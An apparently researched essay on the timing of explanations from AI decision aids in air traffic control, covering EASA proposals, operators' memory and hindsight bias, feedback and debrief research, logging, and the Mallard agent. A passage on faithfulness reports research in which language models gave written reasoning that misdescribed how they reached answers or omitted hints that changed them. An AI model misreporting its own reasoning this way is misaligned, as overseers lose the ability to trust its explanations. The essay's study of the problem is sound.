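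The statement makes more sense for a system that acts by itself in the last few seconds. No one can assess the action before it happens, so the explanation can wait. Collision-avoidance equipment on airliners similarly tells pilots to climb or descend without giving reasons, and pilots are trained to comply at once. EASA's division into before, during and after refers to decisions and actions "taken by the AI-based system", so EASA may have had systems that act by themselves in mind. But the text makes no exception for recommendations that a person still has to approve.

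A user may also be able to assess a recommendation without a full explanation. For EXP-12, EASA suggests six kinds of information that an explanation might contain. Training could provide some of them in the case of A and B:

| Kind of information | Example for A's turn | Could the controller learn it in training? |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | Keep the aircraft apart with a short detour | Yes |
| Assumptions and context used to train the system | It learned from traffic in similar sectors | Yes |
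| The usual way of reasoning | It prefers turns to changes of level | Yes |
| Elements of this situation | It assumes B stays level; C is above A | No |
| Trade-offs | A longer route in exchange for more distance | Only the general policy |
| Sources of data | B's clearance comes from what the controller entered | Only the usual source |

EASA is therefore right that a controller under time pressure doesn't need most of this in real time, except for the facts about this particular conflict, especially the assumption about B. Those facts fit on one line, and the controller may have no other way to see what the system has assumed.

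### The 2025 and 2026 proposals

EASA has since published two more documents, which it still described as proposals in a paper for a conference in September 2026. The first, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 of 10 November 2025, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, and EASA presents it as a response to the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers AI systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and that the consultation was to last three months. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect these general specifications with the existing rules for each part of aviation.

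EASA published the other document, Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. Issue 03 adds more types of AI, including reinforcement learning, and more advanced automation in which the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* places both the rulemaking and Issue 03 in a phase from 2024 to 2027, so neither text was necessarily close to final.

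EASA's summaries of the two proposals don't mention when to give explanations, so it's unclear from them whether "no need or benefit" will remain in the final texts. EASA told Halldale, in comments on the 2025 proposal, that explanations for users are a key element in ensuring that operators understand a system's limitations and can intervene safely. This aim is closer to EXP-12, because a controller who has to intervene within a minute can't wait for the debrief to find out what the system assumed.

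## What operators remember and learn from a later explanation

During a debrief, the controller has no traffic to watch and has time to read an explanation of aircraft A's turn. But the levels, headings and calls of the conflict are no longer in working memory. The controller has to connect "the system assumed that B would hold its level" with what they remember of one minute in a long shift.

### What remains of a busy minute

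People reconstruct events from fragments of memory, what they know about similar events and what they have heard since, and they can't reliably tell these sources apart. A controller who resolved twenty conflicts in a shift will probably remember the strange ones and mix up the routine ones. People also recall less of what happened while their cognitive load was high, as it is in a busy period.

Research with police officers gives an idea of how much professionals remember of an event in which they had to act. In *Memory and the Operational Witness*, Hope, Blocksidge and colleagues (2015) sent 76 Canadian officers in pairs into a four-minute simulated encounter with an armed man. One officer in each pair carried a gun and had to respond, while the other stood alongside and watched. Afterwards both wrote down everything they remembered.

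The officers who acted reported about seven fewer correct details of the encounter than those who watched, a difference of 0.63 standard deviations, but no more incorrect details. In both groups, at least 92% of what officers wrote was accurate, so the main problem with the memories of those who acted was missing details. The two groups remembered a briefing video from before the encounter equally well.

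The officers made many more errors on detailed questions. They answered 94 of these and got 57% right on average. On questions about the man's weapon, officers who had acted were right 55% of the time, compared with 71% for those who had watched.

Nearly a fifth of the officers wrote that the man had pointed a gun at them, although it never left his waistband. The researchers had designed the scene so that officers would expect him to draw. Observers made this mistake about as often as the officers who acted, so having to respond doesn't explain it. A controller might similarly remember, wrongly, checking B's level before approving the turn, because they normally do.

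In a debrief, the operator is like the officer who acted, and a colleague who was watching the same sector may remember more. But controllers are in no physical danger, so their recall may suffer less than that of someone facing a gun.

### Stress during the event and during the debrief

The officers who had to respond were under more stress than the observers, with heart rates that peaked at an average of 126 beats per minute, compared with 112. In a statistical analysis, Hope and colleagues attributed the difference in recall largely to this greater stress. But the officers who had to respond also had more to think about, and heart rate can't fully separate stress from mental effort.

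The effect of stress on memory depends on when it occurs. *The Effects of Acute Stress on Episodic Memory*, a meta-analysis of 113 studies with 6,216 participants, found this pattern:

| When the stress occurs | Usual effect on memory | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Before or during the event | Worse | Better if the event is directly related to the stress and follows it very closely |
| After the event | Better | No improvement if the stress occurs in a different place |
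| Just before or during recall | Worse | None reported |

The first row is hard to apply to a near miss, because the traffic is both the source of the stress and what the controller has to remember. The controller's case may fall under the exception. Researchers also disagree about this row. *The effects of stress on eyewitness memory* reports that eyewitness researchers mostly conclude that stress during an event impairs memory, but findings from basic laboratory research often differ.

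Findings are more consistent for stress during recall, which is the kind that matters for an immediate debrief. *Stress and long-term memory retrieval*, a systematic review, found worse recall in 16 of 25 experiments and better recall in two. However, *Psychosocial stress has weaker than expected effects on episodic memory* found no such effect when it looked only at stress from social situations. A debrief with a supervisor about a near miss is partly a social situation, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

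In Marlatte, Di Nota and Andersen's *Physiological stress differentially impacts cognitive performance during—and memory following—simulated police encounters* (2025), 57 officers responded to simulated emergency calls and then told an instructor what they had seen, heard and done. Officers with higher heart rates during this debrief remembered less about the scene and their own actions.

They were also more likely to have made an error with lethal force. Someone who has just made such an error may be upset in the debrief and may also have missed things earlier, so the correlation doesn't prove that stress during the debrief caused the poorer recall. Either way, the operators whose decisions most need explaining may remember the least about them.

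### Knowing how it turned out

In a debrief, everyone knows whether A and B came too close. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to think that an outcome was more predictable than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports three experiments on this bias with students in Israel.

In the first, students read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a British campaign against Gurka raiders in Nepal in 1814, and estimated the probability of four outcomes. In one group that did not know how the campaign had ended, the average estimate for a British victory was 33.8%. Among students who had read that the British won, it was 57.2%. False endings also raised estimates. Students who had read that the Gurkas won gave them a 38.4% chance on average, compared with 21.3% among those who did not know the ending.

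Knowing the outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons across the events and endings, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Fischhoff also describes this as roughly doubling the odds. If a controller would have given B a 20% chance of climbing into A's path, or odds of 1 to 4, doubling the odds to 2 to 4 gives a remembered chance of about 33%.

The second experiment matters most for debriefs. Fischhoff told 80 other students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending. They still rated the known outcome 9.2 points more likely than students who hadn't been told it, and this effect was not reliably smaller than in the first experiment. In the third experiment, 94 students guessed the answers of people who didn't know the ending, and overestimated how likely those people would rate the known outcome by 8.7 points. A supervisor who tries to judge a controller's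 decision by what the controller knew at the time faces the same difficulty.

The ending students were given also changed which facts seemed important to them. One sentence in the account said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale, students rated its relevance at 4.28 without an ending, 5.78 after a British victory and 4.11 after a Gurka victory. In a debrief about a near miss, the line "assumes B holds level" will look like the most important thing on the screen, even though it was one of many things the controller could have read at the time.

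This can reduce what the controller learns. If B's climb seems obvious in hindsight, the controller has little reason to change how they check recommendations and may just resolve to be more careful. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes it as a form of overconfidence when people underestimate how much they have to learn. But some change of opinion after an outcome is justified. For example, a controller who discovers that a clearance failed to reach the AI system should consider such failures more likely.

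FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat Fischhoff's work and two failed ones. In the successful attempt, Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Hindsight bias is probably real, but Fischhoff's 1975 figures are a poor guide to its size among controllers.

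*Outcome bias* is a related error, in which people judge the quality of a decision by its result. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023), 692 online participants rated medical decisions that turned out well or badly. The same decisions received ratings 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations better after a good result. Among participants who said that outcomes should not count, the difference was still 0.64.

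Pilots make the same error. Paz Goncalves Martins, Köbrich and colleagues (2023), in *All's Well That Ends Well?*, asked 60 pilots with instrument ratings to judge other pilots' decisions about weather. *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias* (Dolan, 2024) describes one of the four scenarios, in which a pilot continues an approach although the radar shows heavy rain. In one version the aircraft lands safely, and in the other a downdraft forces the pilot into an escape manoeuvre. Participants rated decisions as better and less risky when the outcome was good. Pilots with more than 2,000 hours in command were as susceptible as the others.

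Outcome bias is a particular problem for learning from AI recommendations, because most of them are right. A controller who approves ten turns without checking the assumptions will usually see ten good outcomes. An explanation in the debrief could show that one turn was safe only because B happened to stay level, but only if the debrief covers turns that went well.

An explanation given during the task avoids both biases because nobody knows the outcome yet. A debrief might imitate this by stopping the replay before the outcome and showing the explanation then. This would work best with someone who was not involved, since the controller who handled the conflict usually remembers how it ended.

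### What a replay can and cannot restore

A replay of the radar and radio does most to solve the problem of forgotten details. The controller doesn't need to remember B's level at second 20 if the recording shows it. Familiar cues can also bring back other memories, such as a pilot's accent that made a call hard to understand. But a replay can't answer every question that matters for learning:

| Question | Where the answer can come from |
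|---|---|
| Where was B, and what had the controller cleared it to do? | Radar and radio recordings |
| What did the AI system assume about B? | The system's own records, if it kept them |
| Was the assumption on the screen in time? | A recording of the display |
| Did the controller look at it? | Eye tracking, though looking at a text doesn't guarantee reading it |
| What did the controller expect B to do? | The controller's memory |
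| Why did the controller accept the turn? | The controller's memory |

The last two answers determine what the controller needs to learn. A controller who knew about B's clearance but didn't connect it with the turn needs different advice from one who had forgotten the clearance, even though the recordings may look the same in both cases.

A replay may not help here, because in Altmann and Trafton's model a cue revives an intention only if the person had both in mind together. Seeing B's symbol may remind the controller of a plan for B, but it can't bring back a thought about B that the controller never had. The controller may instead infer a plausible reason from the replay and mistake it for a memory.

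An AI explanation can confuse an operator's memory of the event. Hope and colleagues cite an experiment with 861 soldiers in survival training, in which misleading information given after a stressful event altered what they remembered. Correct information might also alter memory. If a controller learns from the explanation that a climb would have brought aircraft A too close to a third aircraft, they may later remember having rejected a climb for that reason. This false memory would do no harm while the controller handles traffic, but it would hide that they never considered the alternatives.

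The only way to preserve the controller's thinking is to record some of it at the time. For example, the controller could press one of two buttons, "checked" or "not checked", when accepting a turn. This takes a second or two, and a busy controller might press "checked" out of habit.

### Immediate and delayed feedback

The delay may affect how much the controller learns, even with a perfect record of the conflict. Educational psychologists have studied for decades how delay affects learning from feedback, which tells learners whether an answer was right and often what the right answer is.

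Kulik and Kulik (1988) reviewed 53 studies of feedback timing in verbal learning and found no single best time. Immediate feedback usually worked better in studies with real classroom quizzes and course material. Delayed feedback usually worked better in experiments where people learned the content of a test, and laboratory studies of list learning had mixed results.

Delayed feedback has the most consistent advantage in controlled experiments with multiple-choice questions. Smith and Kimball (2010), in *Learning from Feedback*, note that delayed feedback was better in seven of the eight studies in Kulik and Kulik's review that used such questions to test people after five to seven days.

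Such comparisons may be flawed because delayed feedback comes closer to the final test. If the test is on day 7, people who get feedback on day 0 have to remember it for seven days, and those who get it on day 1 for only six. *Delayed versus immediate feedback in children's and adults' vocabulary learning* (2009) controlled for this difference, and delayed feedback still led to better results than immediate feedback, which was better than none.

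One common explanation is that a delay makes the learner think about the question twice, some time apart, and people generally remember material better when they space out their study than when they do the same amount all at once. For a controller, an evening debrief would then be a second encounter with the conflict, while reasons shown straight after the instruction would only prolong the first.

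Delayed feedback sometimes works better than immediate feedback in the classroom. The Learning Scientists, a website about the psychology of learning, describes experiments by Mullet and colleagues in which students did better in exams when they received feedback on their homework after a delay. Some of the students had to look at the feedback to get course credit. This requirement matters because late feedback is probably easier to ignore, and a debrief has the same weakness if operators can skip it.

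Immediate feedback works better than delayed feedback when other work fills the delay. In *Retention of esperanto is affected by delay-interval task and item closure*, delays of more than five seconds harmed learning if participants did a distracting task while waiting. Controllers are in a similar situation, since they always handle other traffic between a conflict and its debrief. But Mullet's students presumably also had other things to do between handing in their homework and seeing the feedback, so distraction doesn't always cancel the benefit of a delay. A debrief can also show the conflict again, whereas someone learning a list of words may have forgotten the question by the time the feedback arrives.

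Immediate feedback is also better when the learner would otherwise repeat a mistake. A controller who misunderstands what "B level" means could misread it in ten more conflicts before the debrief. By then the misreading may have become a habit, and one of those conflicts may have gone badly.

Some experiments that seem to favour immediate feedback changed more than the timing. Butler, Karpicke and Roediger (2007) point out that in one well-known comparison, students with immediate feedback kept answering until they were right, whereas the others only read the correct answers the next day. The advantage could have come from the extra attempts as much as from the timing.

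A more basic limit of all this research is that even "immediate" feedback comes after the learner has answered. For the controller, that corresponds to an explanation given just after the instruction to A, when it is too late to choose differently. Feedback research can therefore help a designer choose between explaining in the next quiet spell and explaining in the evening debrief, but it doesn't show how either compares with explaining before the decision.

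### Depending on help that is always there

Explanations given before every decision may also improve operators' performance without improving their skill. Motor-learning researchers, who study how people learn movements, have found a similar problem with feedback. According to the *guidance hypothesis*, developed by the psychologist Richard Schmidt and colleagues in the 1980s, frequent feedback guides learners to the right movement during practice but also makes them depend on the feedback. They use it to correct themselves and pay less attention to how the movement feels.

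In a typical experiment, people practise moving a lever in a set pattern. One group is told the size of its error after every attempt, and another after only some attempts. During practice, the first group may do as well as the second or better. The important comparison is a later test without feedback, where the first group does worse if it has come to depend on constant feedback.

In the case of A and B, missing feedback would correspond to a recommendation that appears without its usual explanation, for instance because of a software fault. A controller who has always seen "assumes B holds level" may have stopped thinking about assumptions, while one who sometimes had to work them out before seeing them in a debrief might still think about them.

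The parallel is inexact because feedback comes after each attempt, while an explanation during the task comes before the decision. That makes it closer to a hint, which might create even more dependence. But dependence does little harm if the help is always available and correct. Drivers, for example, aren't expected to manage without a speedometer. Dependence becomes dangerous if the explanation leaves out the fact that matters, as it would if the system didn't list its assumption about B.

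Withholding some feedback often helps people retain motor skills, but results for verbal material are much less consistent. Judging a recommended turn requires knowledge, perception and quick decisions, so neither kind of research establishes how controllers would learn. Still, the hypothesis gives a good reason to test controllers later without explanations, because their results during practice could be misleading.

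### Pausing to explain or waiting until the end

The closest human parallel to choosing when to explain comes from medical simulation, where an instructor can stop a simulated emergency to discuss what has just happened or wait until it is over. *More Than One Way to Debrief* (Sawyer, Eppich and colleagues, 2016) calls these within-event and postevent debriefing.

Van Heukelom, Begaz and Treat (2010), in *Comparison of Postsimulation Debriefing Versus In-Simulation Debriefing in Medical Simulation*, randomly assigned 161 students to debriefing either during or after simulated resuscitation training. Students debriefed afterwards rated the debriefing as more effective and gave it higher ratings for helping them learn and understand which actions had been right or wrong. Students did not feel that pausing the simulation to debrief made it significantly less realistic.

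These are all opinions about learning that students gave after the session, including the ratings of how much they had known beforehand. Nobody tested what they could do. The type of debrief also differed between the groups, as Schober and colleagues point out in a later trial. Instructors told one group what they should do whenever they made a mistake during the simulation. With the other group, they waited until the end, then encouraged students to reflect and gave them support. Students may have preferred the later debrief only because it was friendlier.

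*Effects of post-scenario debriefing versus stop-and-go debriefing in medical simulation training* (Schober, Kistemaker and colleagues, 2019) corrected both problems. The researchers recruited 50 medical students in Amsterdam, who each had to recognise that a patient's heart had stopped, start resuscitation and use a defibrillator. Half had one debrief of about 15 minutes at the end. The others had three debriefs of about five minutes each, before starting resuscitation, after the first shock and at the end. Instructors used the same style of conversation with everyone.

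Four weeks later, the students repeated the scenario without help. Two researchers scored videos of 48 of them on a scale from −28 to 32, adding points for correct actions and deducting points for errors and delays.

The group debriefed at the end scored 24.10 on average and the stop-and-go group scored 23.75, a difference of −0.35 points (95% confidence interval −2.46 to 1.77). The groups also rated the usefulness of the feedback, their comfort with it and their stress similarly. So the preference that Van Heukelom and colleagues found did not appear when both groups had the same kind of conversation.

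Schober and colleagues suggest that the two methods are equivalent, because the interval excludes a difference of three points, which they had set as the smallest that mattered. Three points is a generous limit. The width of the interval implies a standard deviation of about 3.7 points, so the observed difference was only a tenth of a standard deviation. But pausing could still have been about two-thirds of a standard deviation worse than waiting, or almost half a standard deviation better. The trial therefore rules out a very large effect of timing but not a moderate one.

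It also tested students on the scenario they had already practised, but a controller needs to apply what they learned about aircraft A and B to other aircraft, perhaps with a different wrong assumption. The stop-and-go group also had its last debrief at the end, which made the two conditions more alike.

Schober and colleagues mention a more intensive method, rapid cycle deliberate practice, in which learners alternate between practising a skill and getting brief corrections until they master it. They considered early experience with the method promising but said there was little evidence on skills. In air traffic control, the method would resemble running the same conflict several times in a simulator, with a short explanation after each attempt.

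While the simulator was paused, the students could give the instructor their full attention and then return to a simulated patient whose condition had not changed. Controllers cannot pause live traffic. The result suggests that early explanations need not harm learning if the task stops for them, but it does not show what controllers would learn from reasons they read while A and B keep moving.

### Testing both routes with the same explanations

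Swaroop and colleagues, like the driving researchers, varied when explanations appeared, but only during the task or drive. The medical trials compared explanations given during and after an event, but those explanations came from human instructors. None of these experiments compared giving trained operators the same AI explanations live and in a debrief.

An experiment that did so would need at least three groups of controllers working through the same simulated traffic. The first group would see the reasons beside each recommendation, the second would see them in a replay after the session, and the third would see only the recommendations. Some recommendations would rest on an outdated clearance like B's. Comparing how often each group accepted these in the first session would show whether seeing reasons during the task helps controllers make decisions.

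A second session a week later, with new conflicts and no explanations for anyone, would test what the controllers had learned. If the guidance hypothesis applies to this task, the group that received explanations during the task could do best in the first session and lose its advantage in the second. If those explanations teach controllers what to check, the advantage should last.

Finding enough controllers would be difficult. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

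n = 15.7/d²

people. For a difference of half a standard deviation, that is 63 controllers per group, or 189 in all. The MAHALO project had 34.

The study would need fewer people if each controller tried both kinds of explanation. But a controller who learns in the first half that the system can miss a clearance will remember this in the second. The researchers would therefore have to use a different fault in each half, such as a missed clearance in one and an outdated wind forecast in the other, and vary which fault went with which kind of explanation.

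## Debriefing with the AI system's records

Once the shift is over, an organisation that wants to explain aircraft A's turn needs a way to run the discussion and a record of what the AI system did. Armies and hospitals have long held such debriefs, and there is good evidence that debriefs improve performance. Keeping the record is a newer problem, because a radar recording doesn't show what the system assumed about B.

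### How debriefs work and how much they help

The US Army devised the after-action review in the mid-1970s. *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. The leader plans in advance how to collect data on the exercise. The session starts with the rules and objectives. The leader then asks open questions about what was supposed to happen, what happened and why. The group agrees on a summary, discusses where it fell short and ends with a plan for next time.

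Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, define a debrief by four elements:

- The participants work out lessons for themselves.
- The purpose is to improve, not to judge or punish.
- The discussion is about specific events.
- The information comes from more than one source, such as a colleague, an observer or a recording.

Emailing the controller an explanation of A's turn would not count, because reading it is passive.

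Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined 46 samples from 31 studies. On average, performance was 0.67 standard deviations better with debriefs than without them.

| Samples | Number | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| All | 46 | 0.67 |
| All except three with extreme results | 43 | 0.54 |
| Simulated tasks | 40 | 0.70 |
| Real work | 6 | 0.56 |
| With a facilitator | 34 | 0.75 |
| Without a facilitator | 2 | 0.25 |
| With video or similar aids | 33 | 0.66 |
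| Without such aids | 6 | 0.62 |

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe the overall effect as a 25% improvement, but this doesn't necessarily mean that scores rose by a quarter. Their percentages match a standard conversion of *d*, in which a 25% improvement means that the average person with a debrief does better than 75% of the comparison group instead of 50%.

Most of the studies used simulations, and 28 of the 46 samples were medical. Nearly all the debriefs whose structure was known were at least moderately structured, and the average debrief took 18 minutes. In 29 samples, the same people or teams were only compared before and after, so practice could account for some of the gain, but probably not all of it, because the 17 samples with a separate control group showed a similar effect (*d* = 0.72).

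*A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) later combined 61 studies covering 915 teams and 3,499 individuals, and found a slightly larger average effect (*d* = 0.79). The two figures are not directly comparable, because Keiser and Arthur included several kinds of training results, whereas Tannenbaum and Cerasoli looked only at performance.

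The two meta-analyses differ on recordings. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found almost no benefit from video and similar aids, but only six of their samples did not use them. Keiser and Arthur found that objective recordings of performance consistently made debriefs more effective. They also found that participant-led debriefs worked especially well with such recordings, which casts doubt on the apparent need for a facilitator.

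This is strong evidence for holding debriefs, but it concerns people reviewing their own performance. The studies compared debriefs with no debriefs, so they don't show whether a controller learns more from a debrief than from reasons shown during the task. They also give little guidance on using an AI system's records. Keiser's *A systematic review of technology in the after-action review (or debrief)* covers 91 studies, in which technology mostly served the task itself and researchers paid little attention to its role in the debrief.

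### Reviewing an AI system's decisions

Dodge and colleagues adapted the Army's procedure so that one person can review the decisions of an AI agent and judge when to rely on it. They call the result After-Action Review for AI, or AAR/AI. It has seven steps, shown here for A's turn:

| Step | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A facilitator explains the rules and the situation | The sector and its traffic |
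| 2 | The facilitator explains the agent's objective | Keep aircraft apart with short detours |
| 3 | The reviewer predicts what should happen next | A should climb |
| 4 | The reviewer watches and describes what happened | The system proposed a turn |
| 5 | The reviewer suggests why, then sees the agent's explanation | C is above A, and the system assumes B holds its level |
| 6 | The reviewer decides whether to let the agent make this decision and what to change | Accept the turn only after checking B's clearance |
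| 7 | After the last decision, the reviewer draws general conclusions | The system can miss recent clearances |

Steps 3 to 6 repeat for each decision. Reviewers commit themselves in step 3 before they see the result, which should limit hindsight bias, at least among those who did not handle the conflict.

Dodge and colleagues tried AAR/AI with students in a custom StarCraft II game. Two AI players bought troops in each round and tried to destroy each other's bases. The agent under review chose its purchases by predicting the next two rounds, and its explanation showed part of this search as a tree of possible moves.

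In the first study, 11 students reviewed every third round of a game. Only one said the procedure did not help, though some found the questions repetitive. Several students became certain that the agent was following a long-term plan, such as destroying a particular base. The agent looked only two rounds ahead, so the explanation could not have shown such a plan. A controller could make the same mistake by reading the reasons for A's turn as part of a plan for the whole sector.

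The second study, with 22 other students, compared two kinds of explanation. One gave only the agent's rating of each possible move, and the other also showed what the agent expected to happen after each move. Students given the fuller explanation made 48 comments that drew on it, compared with 20 from the others, and could also point to specific errors, such as a wrong prediction of how many troops the opponent would have. Students who saw only ratings could say they disagreed with the agent's strategy, but not where its reasoning had gone wrong.

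Both studies were small and exploratory, and the fuller explanation offered more to comment on. Still, the result suggests saving an AI system's predictions as well as its scores. Reviewers can check a prediction such as "B will be at the same level in one minute" against the radar recording, which they can't do with a score of 0.87 for the turn.

### How many faults reviewers find

The same research group then ran a controlled experiment on finding faults, reported in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022). The 65 participants had played strategy games for at least ten hours but had never taken a course in AI. They watched a replay of a game that the agent lost and looked for problems in its explanations of two decisions.

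The explanations contained ten faults. In one, the agent predicted two new units from a building that can produce only one per round. In another, it estimated its chance of winning at over 99% if it bought one marine and 0.1% if it bought two.

Everyone saw the same explanations. The 33 people in the AAR/AI group also answered questions about why the agent acted as it did and what they would change. They could label the problems they found, and they had to finish one row of the explanation before starting another. The other 32 could search in any order.

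| Average result | AAR/AI | Free search |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that identified a real fault | 18% | 12% |

On average, AAR/AI participants found about three times as many faults as the comparison group, a large effect (*d* = 1.12). Khanna and colleagues write that these participants were almost six times as likely to find any given fault, but that figure is an odds ratio. A larger share of the AAR/AI group's reports were also correct, so the group was not simply reporting more problems at random, although this difference was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.046).

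The AAR/AI group also spent more time on the task, which may explain part of its success. The experiment can't separate the effect of the extra time from the effects of the questions, the labels and the fixed order. The groups' workload ratings did not differ reliably, but about a fifth of participants did not fill in the questionnaire.

Even with AAR/AI, people missed more than three-quarters of the faults. They had between 10 and 40 minutes for each decision, so an 18-minute debrief would have time for one at most. Khanna and colleagues also exaggerated some of the faults, because people in a pilot test rarely noticed them at their natural size. Controllers know their traffic much better than these players knew the agent's predictions, and "assumes B holds level" is simpler than a search tree. But an organisation shouldn't expect a debrief to reveal a system's faults just because the explanation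 is on screen and nobody is in a hurry.

### What to save for a true explanation

In these experiments, the explanations came directly from the agent's search. A control centre can explain A's turn this reliably only if it has saved the right data.

| What to save | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The inputs, as the system received them, with times | If someone has since entered B's clearance, the replay shows B climbing and the original error disappears |
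| The full output, including rejected alternatives and stated confidence | Nobody can tell whether the system considered a climb |
| The version of the model and its settings | An updated model may not propose the turn at all |
| Any random values used in the calculation | The same model may give a different answer |
| What was on the controller's screen, and when | The debrief may include a reason that the controller never had a chance to read |
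| The controller's actions and radio calls | Nobody can tell whether the controller accepted the turn before the reasons appeared |

The first row is the easiest to get wrong because organisations usually want to keep their most accurate data, but to explain a decision they also need the inaccurate data the system used.

A debrief about one recommendation needs the AI system's original inputs, and a replay built for another purpose may not reproduce them exactly enough. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of UK airspace that can replay recorded radar, clearances and weather. Its radar positions are six seconds apart, and an aircraft flying at 480 knots covers 0.8 nautical miles in that time. Its winds come from data that meteorologists processed afterwards, and they may differ from the winds an AI system had at the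 time. This approach is sensible for a test environment.

EASA's concept paper covers recording in objective EXP-09. The developer should provide the means to record and retrieve the data needed to explain, after operations, how the system behaved and how it interacted with its user. EASA suggests four ways of meeting the objective:

- **EXP-09-1:** Recording starts automatically, no later than the system starts operating, and continues for as long as it operates.
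- **EXP-09-2:** For routine monitoring, the data are sufficient to detect departures from expected behaviour and to establish what each one was, when it happened and how severe it was. They also allow people to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and to follow trends.
- **EXP-09-3:** The people entitled to use the data get timely and complete access, along with the tools to convert them into a readable form.
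- **EXP-09-4:** For accident investigations, the data are sufficient to reconstruct how the system operated and to identify when its cooperation with the user broke down. This may require voice recordings or images of the workstation.

A related objective, EXP-08, adds the results of the system's checks on itself, such as whether its inputs were within the range it was designed for. Those checks would not catch the error about B, because an aircraft in level flight is a normal input. To find that error, someone has to compare the input with the radio recording.

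Article 12 of the EU's AI Act also requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. It doesn't apply directly to certified aviation products, but their regulators have to take the Act's requirements into account in their own rules. EASA's proposal of November 2025 responds to Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which includes Article 12. When the logging requirement will apply to air traffic control therefore depends on when EASA's rules take effect.

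Article 12 applies directly to some other operators' systems, such as an AI safety component in an electricity grid's control room. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date from which it would apply to these systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 December 2027 at the latest. An organisation that wants to hold debriefs needs the recordings whichever date applies.

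### A plausible story or the actual cause

An explanation written in the evening may fit all the saved data and still be wrong about why the system proposed the turn. For example, the turn may have been the shortest detour even though the detour's length played no part in the system's calculation. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the output. Controllers who learn from an unfaithful explanation may prepare for the wrong errors and overlook those the system makes.

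Language models show the problem clearly because they can write a fluent explanation for almost anything. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it instead described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

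Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested the reasoning that models write out before they answer by adding hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are from early 2025, so the percentages may be quite different for current ones. The written reasoning usually gave no sign that anything was missing, and the researchers knew that the hint mattered only because they had also asked the question without it.

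A similar comparison can test an explanation of A's turn. Engineers can load the saved inputs and the same version of the model, change B from level flight to a climb, and rerun the calculation. If the system still proposes the turn, its choice probably did not depend on B staying level, even if the explanation gives that as a reason. If it proposes something else, B's level flight mattered, though other inputs may have mattered too. This test takes far too long for a controller with 60 seconds, but engineers could easily run it when preparing a debrief.

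A language model can still help turn technical records into readable sentences. Reviewers need to be able to check each sentence against the record, because the model may add a reason that the record doesn't contain.

### Mallard's record of its own search

Saving the reasons while the system is calculating avoids much of this problem. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, published in January 2026, describes an agent called Mallard that is designed to do this. Mallard works in airspace where aircraft follow fixed, parallel lanes, so it would probably move A to another lane or level instead of turning it by twenty degrees. It repeats these steps every few seconds:

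1. It makes an efficient plan for each aircraft, as if there were no conflicts.
2. It simulates up to an hour of traffic, including changes in wind, slow responses from pilots and a loss of radio contact.
3. It takes the earliest conflict and classifies it by whether the aircraft are climbing or descending, the angle at which they meet, and their relative speed.
4. It tries the solutions for that type of conflict in a fixed order of priority, and simulates all the traffic again after each one.
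5. If a solution causes a new conflict, it tries to resolve that as well. After three solutions in a row without success, it goes back and tries another.
6. It accepts the first plan that keeps all the aircraft apart.

Mallard keeps a history that links each conflict to its type, the solution chosen and the resulting change of plan. Controllers and instructors can move backwards and forwards through this history after a training scenario. During live traffic, the display would show only the planned paths, the instructions ready to issue, and any conflicts and their suggested solutions. Controllers could still ask for the detailed reasons.

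Since the history comes from the search that made the decision, nobody has to guess the reasons later. But an instructor could still misdescribe it by saying that Mallard chose the best solution, when it actually stops at the first one that passes the simulation. Instructors also can't use the history to justify the order in which Mallard tries solutions, which reflects the views of the experts who helped design it.

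An accurate record can also contain a false assumption. If B's new clearance never reached Mallard, the history would correctly show a simulation in which B stayed level, and the controllers need to find out about that error.

British controllers have reviewed Mallard's logic in walkthroughs. The developers have built prototypes of both displays but have not yet tested whether the replay helps controllers find faults or learn. Mallard can produce this kind of history only because it follows explicit rules. A neural network that proposed the same manoeuvre would have no list of conflict types and solutions to save, so its developers would have to rely more on tests like changing B's level.

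### What a debrief misses, and what can be done about it

A debrief comes too late to change the decision under review, and the same fault may recur before anyone discusses it. If ten controllers each handled 20 conflicts in a shift, and the system missed a relevant clearance in 2% of them, the fault would occur four times, on average, before the evening debrief. Controllers therefore need a way to report a suspected fault immediately, and supervisors need a way to warn the other controllers or switch the function off. The debrief can then deal with the causes.

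Another limit is that there is time to discuss only a few events. Reviewing routine turns as well as near misses would help, if there are enough of them. If a share *p* of all turns contains the fault, the chance that a random sample of *n* turns includes at least one such case is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

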